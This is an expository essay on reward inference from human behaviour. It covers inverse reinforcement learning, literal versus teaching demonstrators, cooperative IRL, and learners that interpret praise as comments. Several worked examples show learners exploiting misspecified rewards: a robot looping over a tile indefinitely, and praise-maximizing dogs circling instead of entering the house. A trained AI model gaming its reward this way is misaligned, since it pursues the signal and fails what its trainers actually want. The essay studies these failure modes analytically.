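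Researchers can still use a convention to select one of the equivalent rewards, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. For example, fixing the goal at 10 points makes 0.91 the only possible value for a loop. But this doesn't show whether the 0.91 points represent enjoyment or a teacher's wish to be understood.

Her beliefs may be ambiguous too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from an agent's reward to its whole model of the world, including its beliefs about cause and effect. The woman might not care about orange but wrongly believe that stepping on it twice opens a door.

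### Separating what she wants from how she acts on it

The problem gets worse if the observer considers any account of how people turn their wants into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which is everything that turns that reward into behavior, including her biases. In the detour, the woman's stance, teaching or simply acting, can be treated as part of the planner, since she may want the same things from the board in both cases and still walk differently.

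Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behavior is compatible with any reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behavior. The demonstrator might hate orange, love it or not care, and in each case some planner would make her loop.

An observer who looks only for simplicity has no reason to reject such planners, however absurd they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Given a program for the woman's behavior, a few extra instructions turn it into a planner that ignores rewards, and a few others turn it into a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. Both explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation of her behavior can be. A short addition also reverses any sensible explanation, so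 that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always picks the option she wants least.

They conclude that he needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that observation alone can't provide these. People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they presumably share such assumptions. The viewers in Schachner and Carey's experiments seem to have assumed that someone who wants to reach a box goes towards it, because they stopped seeing the box as Tim's goal when he kept jumping away from it.

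Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that the absurd explanations are short assumes a reasonable programming language, and they only conjecture, with supporting arguments, that a realistic account of someone's wants and biases is longer. Their conclusion also applies to an observer who considers every possible planner. The observer in the table can reach a verdict because he considers only two, but he could be wrong if the woman is doing something he never considered. He could also ask her why she looped, and in practice he should, but he would then be assuming that people usually know their reasons and report them truthfully.

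### When the wrong explanation does harm

Mistaking a teacher for someone who likes the tile doesn't always matter. Skalse and Abate note that a designer who only wants a machine to imitate a person can use a reward that isn't really hers. The mistake matters more when predicting what she would do in new conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their behavior under very high taxes on new cars, then used those preferences to predict the effects of lower taxes. If the audience leaves, the woman who likes orange will keep looping and the teacher will stop, so a prediction based on the wrong explanation will fail.

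Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the observer's model are harmless. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice and has unlimited data will still learn a reward that makes the right actions best if the person takes every action sometimes and the truly best one most often. The teacher who loops 40 percent of the time meets this condition. An observer who takes her literally overvalues each loop by 0.91 points, but walking straight on is still worth more than looping (10 points against 9.91), so a robot that plans with this reward will take her directly to the goal.

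If she instead loops 60 percent of the time, perhaps because her pupil is slow, the same observer assigns each loop 1.01 points. Looping forever is then worth 10.09 points in total, slightly more than reaching the goal, so the robot would carry her around the orange tile indefinitely.

Even at 40 percent, the robot can get her second choices wrong. If the direct way is closed, it may have to choose between a route to the goal that loops over orange, worth 9 points to her, and a plain route worth 9.5. It will choose orange because it values that route at 9.91. This fits another of Skalse and Abate's theorems, which says that an observer who assumes Boltzmann choice is guaranteed to rank all her possible ways of behaving correctly only if he is wrong about nothing except the temperature.

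The standard models are also sensitive to the discount factor. If the observer thinks that γ is 0.99, an indifferent woman loses only 0.1 points by looping. At the same temperature, she would loop 39 percent of the time through carelessness alone, so he would have almost no reason to explain a loop by teaching or a love of orange. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. However, their theorems concern whether the best actions come out exactly right, and they expect small errors in the discount factor to do little damage.

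Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), treats the size of the error as an important separate question. It cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced those errors. A rough model of teaching may therefore help an observer even if real teachers don't follow it closely.

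### Ruling out rewards and changing the board

The easiest way for an observer to tell teaching from liking the route is to rule out some rewards in advance. If he is sure that nobody cares about the color of a tile, a loop raises the probability he gives to teaching from 0.3 to 0.94. An observer who knew the rules of the colored-tile game could reasonably assume this, because nobody could gain points by stepping on orange. At home, where people do have favorite colors, the assumption would be reckless. If the demonstrator does like orange, each new loop will make him surer that she is teaching.

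He can also watch her in another environment. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed that combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity about a reward. For example, a literal woman behaves identically on the original board under two rewards: 10 points for the goal and 0.91 for a loop, or −0.11 for the goal and −0.10 for a loop. If the board also had a door next to the orange tile through which she could leave with 0 points, she would practically never use it under the first reward, but under the second she would leave at the first opportunity about 45 percent of the time.

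This separates two rewards for a woman who is known to be literal. To find out whether she is teaching, the observer needs a board on which she would act differently if she were teaching than if she just liked the route. Suppose a beginner already knows that orange is safe but isn't sure about purple. A teacher should loop over purple, while someone who likes orange should stay with orange.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that if any planner is possible, observing the person in more environments may never settle the question. A strange enough planner could turn a love of orange into loops over purple. The new board helps because the observer has a definite idea of how a teacher would act on it and how someone with a favorite color would.

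### With and without an audience

Without an audience, a teacher loses her reason to loop, but stepping on the tile is just as pleasant. Suppose the woman loops while a beginner is watching and later crosses the same board alone. If she doesn't loop this time, the probability that she was teaching rises from 0.75 to 0.83, and the probability that she likes the tile falls from 0.30 to 0.18. If she does loop, the probability that she likes the tile rises to 0.96, and the probability that she was teaching falls to 0.33, almost back to where it started. The observer no longer needs teaching to explain her first loop, though she may still have been teaching.

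She has to believe that she is alone. The observer can watch from hiding, but a camera she knows about may affect her as a person would, since people sometimes change their choices when they know that an algorithm will learn from them. If she loops only in company, the observer can conclude that the loops have something to do with other people, but not that she is teaching, because she may be showing off.

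If a record of her behavior leaves out the audience, a teacher can look like someone who enjoys the orange tile. Suppose she meets a beginner next to the tile on 40 percent of her walks, and loops once on those walks but never on the others. A list of the tiles she stepped on shows only that she loops on 40 percent of walks, apparently at random. An observer who fits the literal model to how often she makes that first loop will again estimate her enjoyment at 0.91 points.

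Economists treat choices as partly random because the researcher sees only some of what the person sees, as Rawat and Rust explain. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for learning how people choose routes and activities, warns that if the data leave out part of the situation, the learned reward may end up including people's beliefs or constraints. An unrecorded audience could distort the reward in the same way. Ignoring the audience is probably harmless in the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, which learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, because few drivers take a detour to teach anyone. It would be riskier for a household robot whose owner knows that it is learning from her.

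### With an audience that already knows

A teacher should also stop looping once her pupil has learned the lesson, as the teacher in Ho and colleagues' model does, while someone who enjoys the tile has no such reason to stop. If one loop convinces the beginner that orange is safe, she has no more reason to loop on her next walk than she would in an empty room, so the calculation is the same as before. If she walks straight past the tile, the probability that she was teaching rises to 0.83, and if she loops again, the probability that she likes the tile rises to 0.96.

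She might have stopped because she was bored, though. People tire of things they enjoy, but the table gives a woman who likes the tile the same chance of looping every time. The observer can check by bringing in a new beginner, who would give her a reason to loop again if she were teaching but not if she were bored. If she loops once for each of three beginners and never again for the same one, the probability that she is teaching rises to 0.94, and the probability that she likes the tile falls to 0.09, about what it was at the start.

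The order of her loops matters because the formula for the rationalizing reward works only for a policy that depends on the state alone. If the state is only her position on the board, a woman simply acting on the fitted reward is equally likely to loop on every pass. She can match how often the teacher loops on average, but not the teacher's pattern of when to loop. Real teachers won't follow that pattern perfectly either.

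An observer who is determined to take her literally has one more option. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the state can include everything that has happened so far, so the observer could say that she enjoys the orange tile only when the person watching hasn't yet seen her cross it twice. This fits her behavior perfectly, but hardly anyone would call it liking a tile. If her enjoyment depends on what someone else knows, then for most purposes she wants that person to know it, which on Ho and colleagues' account makes her a teacher.

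## A robot that does not know whether it is being taught

The designer of a household robot has to decide in advance how it will interpret its owner's actions. An owner who knows that the robot is learning from her has a reason to teach it, and several researchers have proposed robots that account for this. Whether this helps depends on what happens when the robot is wrong about whether she is teaching.

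### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the owner and the robot as players in a game. Both receive the owner's reward, but only she knows what it is. The robot can do well only by finding out what she wants, so she has a reason to help it learn, even though no rule of the game requires her to teach. Sharing her reward doesn't mean copying her desires, so a robot that watches her make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

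In the main example, a woman and a robot make office supplies. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. If she does that when the robot is there, it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

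A literal person makes one of each only if she values the two items exactly equally. The teacher in this game does so whenever a paperclip's share of the total value is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A robot that expected teaching would infer only that she values the items about equally, but it would still make 50 of both. The improvement therefore comes entirely from the woman's teaching, and a literal robot benefits as much as a pragmatic one. If all preferences are equally likely, teaching raises the average total only from 69 to about 69.3.

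Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who steered a robot around a grid where some areas were more valuable than others. The literal demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. The teacher visited the other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot inferred the reward more accurately from the teacher and then earned more by acting on its estimate. The robot interpreted both demonstrators literally, so this experiment again measures how much teaching helps a literal robot.

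The best pair of strategies for the person and the robot provably needs to depend only on the current situation and the robot's current beliefs about the reward. That makes such a pair much easier to compute than in most games with private information. However, the two would have to agree on their strategies beforehand, and a robot can't assume that its owner knows the solution.

### A robot that expects teaching

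In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) replaced the perfectly rational human in this game with a noisy one. She chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, but she values each action by how well the team will do, including the effect on what the robot believes. The robot interprets her actions on the assumption that she chooses this way. They solve for an equilibrium, in which her way of choosing and the robot's way of interpreting are consistent with each other, instead of stopping at a particular recursion level.

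In a simulated kitchen, a woman wants soup, but the robot thinks she probably wants salad. She waits when she could have added spinach. A literal robot assumes she acts as though it already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out what she wants. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to let it know, so it concludes that she wants soup. She does the same thing in both cases, so the different results come entirely from how the robot interprets her behavior. In the office-supplies game, the robot's interpretation had no effect on the results.

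With four recipes, these were the chances of cooking the right meal:

| Temperature of the simulated human | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| 0 (perfectly rational) | 71% | 100% |

The gain is large unless she is very erratic, but both players change between the columns, so the table doesn't separate her contribution from the robot's. The simulated woman also behaves exactly as the robot expects, whereas real people might settle on a different equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the red object works if the person and the robot both expect it, but if only one of them does, the robot fetches the wrong object every time.

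### Four pairings of person and robot

Milli and Dragan asked what happens when the robot expects the wrong kind of person. Let H0 be a literal person and H1 a pedagogic one, and let R0 be a literal robot and R1 a pragmatic one. U(H, R) is the payoff that a person and a robot share, such as the points they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. In any game with a shared payoff:

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

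The proof has a step for each inequality. The inequality U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) holds because the pragmatic robot is, by definition, the best response to a pedagogic person. This assumes the robot has the right model of how she teaches.

A teacher adapts to the literal robot, and Milli and Dragan assume that she does at least as well with it as she would by acting literally, so U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0). She doesn't have to be a perfect teacher for this to hold.

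The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), assuming that the literal model describes her correctly.

Together these steps imply that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal person. The same proof applies to any two neighboring recursion levels, not just 0 and 1.

We can check the ranking on the lawn from the first section. Suppose the robot sees one walk and then has to run an errand. Crossing the lawn is worth 3 points if grass is allowed and costs 1 point if it is forbidden, and the pavement is worth 0. Both robots cross after seeing the person on the grass. After seeing her on the pavement, the literal robot still thinks there is a 1/3 chance that grass is allowed, so it expects to gain 1/3 of a point by crossing, and it crosses. The pragmatic robot is sure that grass is forbidden and keeps off.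 With even odds on the lawn and a perfect teacher as the pedagogic person, the average payoffs are:

| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 1.5 | 1 |
| Literal person | 0.75 | 1 |

The payoffs are in the order the theorem requires, although the two literal-robot payoffs are equal. The theorem can fail without the proof's "best response" condition. If we instead scored each robot by the probability it gives to the truth, the literal robot would average 2/3 with a literal person and the pragmatic robot 3/4, which reverses the last inequality. This score rewards overconfidence, so reporting honest beliefs isn't a best response.

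### What happened with real teachers

To test the ranking on people, Milli and Dragan used the colored-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues collected, half from people who were just playing and half from people showing a partner which colors were safe. Each robot watched a demonstration and guessed which of the eight possible reward functions was true. The pragmatic robot used Ho and colleagues' 2018 model of a teacher who plans over the observer's beliefs, with the settings that best matched people's behavior.

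The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were simply playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching, as the theorem predicts. But the first inequality failed, because the pragmatic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one even with the teachers' demonstrations. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is more accurate to say that the literal robot did no worse, though Milli and Dragan sometimes write that it did better.

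The programs worked properly. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers that followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot beat the literal one. So the failure must come from a difference between the real teachers and the model.

### People who teach only some of the time

One possible difference is that people who are supposed to be teaching don't always teach. When Milli and Dragan compared how well the two models fitted each person, the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0 percent of the teaching group, and the literal model fitted better for 89.7 percent of those who were simply playing.

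These percentages also show how well an observer could infer stance from behavior. If someone is equally likely to be in either group, a better fit to the pedagogic model raises the probability that she was asked to teach to 0.87, and a better fit to the literal model lowers it to 0.25. An observer who went by the better fit would classify four people in five correctly, far better than the musicians did with the piano recordings. But the fits used the true reward, which a robot in this position wouldn't know, and some people who were asked to teach may not have done so.

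Milli and Dragan then simulated a population in which only 70 percent of demonstrators taught. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

They also considered people who switch between teaching and simply acting from one move to the next, using the mixture described in the first section, where α is the probability that a given move is pedagogic. For the teaching group as a whole, the best value of α was 0.5, but even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model. This is probably because a single very improbable move can sharply lower a pure model's score. If the pedagogic model gives a move a probability of one in a million and the literal model gives it 1/2, a mixture with only 1 percent of the literal model raises the probability to 0.005. The better fit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people switch back and forth.

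When every simulated person used an α of 0.5, the pragmatic robot was right 97 percent of the time. When each simulated person had the α that best fitted a real participant, its accuracy dropped to 90 percent. The individual values varied a lot and tended to form two clusters, which the average did not show.

Milli and Dragan acknowledge that neither kind of mixture explains the result with real teachers. At 90 percent, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one. People must also have differed from the model in unidentified ways that harmed the pragmatic robot more. One possible difference is that real teachers do not always know exactly what the observer believes, although the model assumes they do.

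Giving the robot the mixture as its model of the teacher made it no more accurate. Milli and Dragan introduce the idea as a robot that estimates how pedagogic each person is, but their plotted results appear to use one value of α for everybody. A robot that estimated α separately for each person while inferring the reward might do better, especially if people do fall into two clusters.

### Better predictions and worse inferences

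It may seem odd that a model can fit people much better without helping the robot. Milli and Dragan give a small example in which the model that predicts behavior better is actually worse for inferring the reward. A person has one of two rewards, A or B, and can make one of three moves. We can call the moves left, middle and right. The data contain nine cases:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
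| Reward A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models correctly predict that people with reward A go left with probability 2/3 and take the middle with probability 1/3. For people with reward B, the first model gives the middle a probability of 1/3 and right 2/3. The second wrongly swaps these, giving the middle 2/3 and right 1/3. The first model gives the nine observed moves a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, four times as high as the second model's (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵.

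Now suppose the robot sees only the moves and starts with even odds on A and B. Under both models, left can only mean A and right can only mean B, so the second model's mistake about how often people go right does no harm. Only the three middle moves are ambiguous. The first model treats the middle as equally likely under A and B, so it gives the true reward a probability of 1/2 each time, or 1/8 for all three. The second model gives B a probability of 2/3. Since B was the true reward in two of the three cases, it gives the right answers a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.148, which is higher than 1/8. (The paper prints one exponent too high in this last product, which would reverse the result.)

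The first model matches the data perfectly but loses here because the robot's prior doesn't reflect that B is the true reward in six of the nine cases. The second model's mistake happens to compensate for the wrong prior. If the robot starts with a probability of 2/3 for B, the first model also scores 0.148 and the second drops to 0.128. In the colored-tile experiment, everybody played all eight reward functions, so the robot's even prior was correct and can't be what went wrong.

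The gap can also arise with a correct prior if both models are imperfect. One model might predict exactly how fast a woman walks but not whether she would cross an open lawn, while another predicts whether she would cross but gets her speed wrong. If her speed has nothing to do with the lawn, the first model could predict her movements better overall and still be useless for inferring whether grass is allowed. Ho and colleagues' model had to predict every step on the board, and many of those steps would have carried little information about the colors. Training a model directly on how well it recovers the reward would avoid this problem, but Milli and Dragan point out that such training is much harder to compute.

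### When it pays to expect a teacher

In her doctoral thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) recommends the literal model as a simple choice that holds up even when people may be teaching. The data from the tile game support this, but the theorem alone doesn't, because it compares a literal robot watching a teacher with a pragmatic robot watching a literal person. A designer chooses only the robot, so she needs to know which robot does better with the people it will meet.

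If a share p of them teach, the pragmatic robot does better on average when:

p [U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0)] > (1 − p) [U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1)]

The left side is what the pragmatic robot gains with teachers, and the right side is what it loses with everyone else. On the lawn, it gains 0.5 points with each teacher and loses 0.25 with each literal person, so it is the better choice if more than a third of people teach. Reading a teacher literally is therefore the bigger mistake here. This is consistent with the theorem, because the literal robot still earns more from a teacher (1 point) than the pragmatic robot earns from a literal person (0.75). The literal robot falls further short of the best possible score because that score is 1.5 with a teacher and 1 with a literal person.

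The better choice of robot also depends on how much crossing an open lawn is worth. If it is worth 10 points instead of 3, a robot loses much more by keeping off unnecessarily. The pragmatic robot still gains 0.5 with a teacher but now loses 2 with a literal person, so it is the better choice only if more than 80 percent of people teach. If crossing an open lawn is worth only 1 point, both robots keep off after seeing someone on the pavement, so the choice between them makes no difference.

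When real people taught on the colored tiles, the pragmatic robot gained nothing over the literal one, so taken at face value the data favor the literal robot whatever p is. But the data come from a single game with about 30 people in each group, and the result depends on one model of teaching. We can't determine from the theorem whether a better model would reverse it. When Ho and colleagues told human observers of these paths that their partner was trying to teach them, the observers became slightly more accurate, so people's idea of how teachers behave may be better than the model.

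A robot can also allow for both kinds of person. If it knows p and has the right model of each kind, it can choose the best response to the whole population, so on average it does at least as well as either of the other robots. On the lawn, with 3 points for crossing, it acts like the literal robot when p is below 1/3 and like the pragmatic robot when p is higher.

The robot does better than if it were always literal or always pragmatic when it can first learn something about the individual. Suppose half of people teach, and the robot first sees its owner at another lawn that it already knows is open. She doesn't know that the robot knows this. If she takes the pavement there, she must be literal, and the robot can interpret her literally from then on. If she crosses the grass, the probability that she teaches rises to 2/3, and the robot should interpret her pragmatically. It then averages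 about 1.19 points on its errand, compared with 1.125 if it is always pragmatic and 1 if it is always literal. The gain is modest and depends on both literal people and teachers behaving as the robot expects.

### Artificial teachers and learners

Simulated agents let researchers try all four pairings of tutor and learner without recruiting anyone. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022) reported that pedagogic tutors and pragmatic learners did substantially better than standard learning from demonstrations. Their fuller study, *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, includes a task in which robot arms arrange three blocks. If the red and green blocks are close together and the teacher wants blue next to green, moving the blue block over to them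 doesn't show which of the two it was meant to be next to, but moving the green block over to the blue one does.

The learner had to infer the goal from a demonstration and be able to reach it. These scores multiply its success rates at the two:

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive teacher, literal learner | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Naive teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
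| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogic teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations, the naive teacher and pragmatic learner do much better than the pedagogic teacher and literal learner. Despite appearances, this is consistent with Milli and Dragan's theorem, because "pragmatic" means something different here. This learner has no model of the teacher. It gets an extra reward whenever it can infer from its own movements which goal it was pursuing. It interprets a teacher by inferring which goal would have made it move the same way, so moving distinctively for each goal helps it understand any teacher, including one who isn't trying to be clear. The results therefore suggest that some improvements in interpretation carry little risk because they don't depend on whether the person is trying to teach, though they don't show that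 it is safe to expect teaching from a literal person.

### How wrong can the model be?

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward a robot infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove that they can. When actions can vary continuously, they show that for any set of demonstrations there is a possible person who differs from the robot's model by as little as we like, but whose reward the robot infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by changing the modeled behavior at exactly the actions the robot happened to see. Real people are unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

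They then prove a more reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities for each action are from the person's real ones. It counts only the situations she gets into. The constant c comes from a condition on both the person and the model. Roughly, if raising some part of the reward has begun to make an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. Hong and colleagues, who don't study teaching, find that many natural biases satisfy this condition in their experiments, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

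They conclude that better models of people will steadily improve the inferred reward, but the inequality supports a weaker claim because it only sets an upper bound on the error. A better model lowers that bound, but the error can still rise while staying below it, so the result is compatible with Milli and Dragan's example of the nine moves.

In Hong and colleagues' test with human data, ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. They often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players, then gave the robot a series of models, starting with a nearly perfect player and moving gradually towards the imitation. The robot estimated the pad's location more accurately as the model came closer to the imitation.

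This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the one on the colored tiles. Each new model was a step directly towards the right answer, whereas a researcher who revises a model of teaching may fix one mistake and introduce another. Combining ten people into one imitation also removed the differences between individuals, which were part of what hurt the pragmatic robot's performance in Milli and Dragan's simulations.

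In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan tested how rough a model of a person can be and still be useful. In their simulations, a robot that knew what kind of irrationality a person had often inferred the reward much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice, even when it was wrong about the degree. Allowing for shortsightedness helped with a shortsighted person even when the robot assumed the wrong type. On the colored tiles, a rough model of teaching did not help in this way. But the researchers chose how their simulated people departed from perfect rationality, and real teachers could differ from the model in any way.

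### Allowing for neither

A robot that considers only literal and pedagogic people has to interpret everything a person does as one or the other. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, built a robot that can also infer that a person's behavior is unrelated to any reward it knows about. Suppose a woman pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her, and her push happens to lower the arm slightly. If the robot represents distance from the table but not distance from people, an ordinary learning robot would infer that she wants the arm nearer the table.

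This robot first checks whether there was an easier way to get the same result. If she had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed it straight down with much less effort, so a sideways push is probably about something else. The robot estimates how likely the push is to be relevant to what it knows, and changes its beliefs about the reward only to that extent. Ideally it would infer relevance and reward together, as an observer can do with stance and reward, but this takes too long while the arm is moving, so Bobu and colleagues split the calculation into two steps. When twelve people corrected a real robot arm, its estimates of relevance were significantly higher for corrections that concerned something it knew about.

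A robot watching someone choose whether to cross a lawn could treat teaching in a similar way. Suppose it is mainly pragmatic but leaves a 20 percent chance that her choice of route has nothing to do with the lawn, in which case she takes each route half the time. After seeing her on the pavement, it gives "allowed" a probability of 0.1 instead of 0, so a sign welcoming people onto the grass could still raise that probability later.

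Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier for people to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid simulations suggest one way to do this. They varied how carefully the literal robot expected people to act, and the teacher got the best results with a robot that expected a moderate number of mistakes. A robot that expected random behavior learned nothing from her. One that expected perfection predicted the same path for many rewards, so she could not show it which one was hers.

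## Trainers who reward and punish, and learners that infer their strategy

The people in the last section mostly taught by acting while a robot watched. A trainer can also let the learner act and then respond with praise, a treat or a scolding. The learner can interpret praise as a quantity to maximize, or as a comment on its last action that helps it work out what the trainer wants. The same two interpretations apply to ratings of a language model's output.

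*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) notes that psychologists have often assumed that praise influences a learner in the same way as any other good outcome. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested which kind of learner people's praise suits.

### A loop that earns praise

Let f be the feedback for taking action a in state s, with praise positive and scolding negative. A learner that maximizes praise values the action at

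Q(s, a) = f + γ max Q(s′, ·)

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. A learner that treats praise as a comment considers every behavior π that the trainer might have in mind:

P(π | history) ∝ P(π) × Π P(f | s, a, π)

The product runs over all the feedback so far. If the task is a single choice, such as pressing one of two levers, both learners end up doing the same thing, but they can behave differently when the task takes several steps.

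In Ho and colleagues' task, a dog called Fido has to cross a three-by-three grid of garden tiles, from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are flowerbeds, which he must avoid.

Suppose Fido's owner praises each right step (+1) and scolds each wrong one (−1). Fido has reached the middle of the top row, and the house is one step to his right. If he goes in, he earns 1 point and the lesson ends. But he can also step down into the flowerbeds (−1), left onto the path again (+1), up (+1) and right (+1), which returns him to where he was with a gain of 2 points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, circling forever is worth 4.18 points and going in is worth 1, so Fido never enters the house if he maximizes praise. If he instead treats the feedback as comments on his steps, he learns that stepping into the flowerbeds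 was wrong and goes in.

An owner could train the first Fido by making the house worth more than 4.18 points, scolding him more than twice as hard for stepping into the flowerbeds, or no longer praising him along the way. People who use praise as an incentive should avoid such loops, or at least remove them once the dog starts to circle, but people who use it to comment on his steps have no reason to.

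### What the trainers did

In the first experiment, 39 online participants each saw 24 different dogs take a single step, covering every possible step in the garden. They responded on a scale that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Afterwards they judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures, such as two scoldings followed by three praises, to no feedback at all. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that would make at least one loop worth repeating for a dog. Where a loop mixed scolding with praise, the participant's own judgments determined whether it counted. The longest loop, six steps through the flowerbeds, earned an average of 1.20 points.

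Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with a scale of purely physical feedback for half the participants and purely verbal feedback for the rest, because a shock might seem like an incentive and "Good dog!" like a comment. The type of feedback made no detectable difference, with profitable loops appearing for 36 of 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

A sensible trainer might praise every step at first and then stop, but the trainers in the first experiment never saw a dog improve. In the second experiment, people trained one dog that the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of feedback. After two perfect days, walking the six-step loop still earned the dog 0.67 points on average. After seven, it earned 0.19, which was not reliably above zero. People still gave clearly positive feedback for the right steps along the path, but this longer version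 weakens the case, since the researchers tested no other loop. A trainer who uses feedback to comment would also say less to a dog that already knows the way, just as a teacher on the colored tiles stops looping once the observer has learned the color.

The third experiment is the most informative because the dogs actually learned from the feedback. Each of 180 people trained one dog for ten days of up to ten steps each. The dog ran one of six algorithms, four that maximized praise and two that treated it as comments. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that treated praise as comments reliably learned to go into the house, while the others kept collecting praise on the way. The overall result was the same in two further versions, one with dogs that never explored at random and one with a four-year-old boy in place of the dog.

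The praise-maximizing dogs could be taught. Simulated trainers taught all six algorithms by praising the dog only for reaching the house and scolding every step backwards or into the garden. But people didn't reduce their praise for intermediate steps any more with the dogs that exploited it than with the others. In the first version, they gave more of this praise to the algorithms that could plan ahead, which exploited it best.

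### Comments or badly designed incentives

These results show convincingly that people's praise suits a learner that treats it as comments, but they are weaker evidence about what people intend. Ho and colleagues mention that even researchers who understand reinforcement learning often create such loops by mistake. A trainer may mean her praise as an incentive without foreseeing the loop, and may not understand why the dog starts circling.

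She may also expect the dog to be shortsighted. In the example above, going straight in becomes the better choice for Fido once his discount factor is below about 0.74. Praising every step then works as an incentive, because he doesn't plan far enough ahead to exploit it. Engineers have used the same fix by building learners that give most weight to immediate feedback, although according to Ho and colleagues this also stops them from generalizing usefully to later actions. Participants judged that dogs would accept two scoldings for three praises, which suggests that they didn't think of dogs as completely shortsighted. But a dog could like that sequence overall without planning to bring it about.

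The feedback in the first experiment didn't always fit the communicative model either. When Ho and colleagues grouped participants by feedback pattern, 15 people praised right steps and punished wrong ones, as the model predicts. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and the remaining 8 fell into smaller groups. The group of 16 may have been teaching Fido to stay on the path before teaching him where to go. A learner that took their praise to mean "that was the right step" would sometimes be misled.

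Other evidence also suggests that people punish in order to be understood. In *Punishment*, people expected a punishment that communicated something at no cost to the offender to work as well as one that imposed a cost. Ho and colleagues also cite studies in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if he showed that he understood why he was punished. But even a punishment meant as a comment seems to depend on being unpleasant, since hardly anyone would use a shock to mean "correct".

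### What silence means

A learner that treats feedback as comments on its behavior must also interpret the absence of feedback. Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015), in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, point out that a trainer may withhold a reward to show that the learner has failed, or withhold a punishment to show that it is doing well, so silence can mean opposite things from different trainers.

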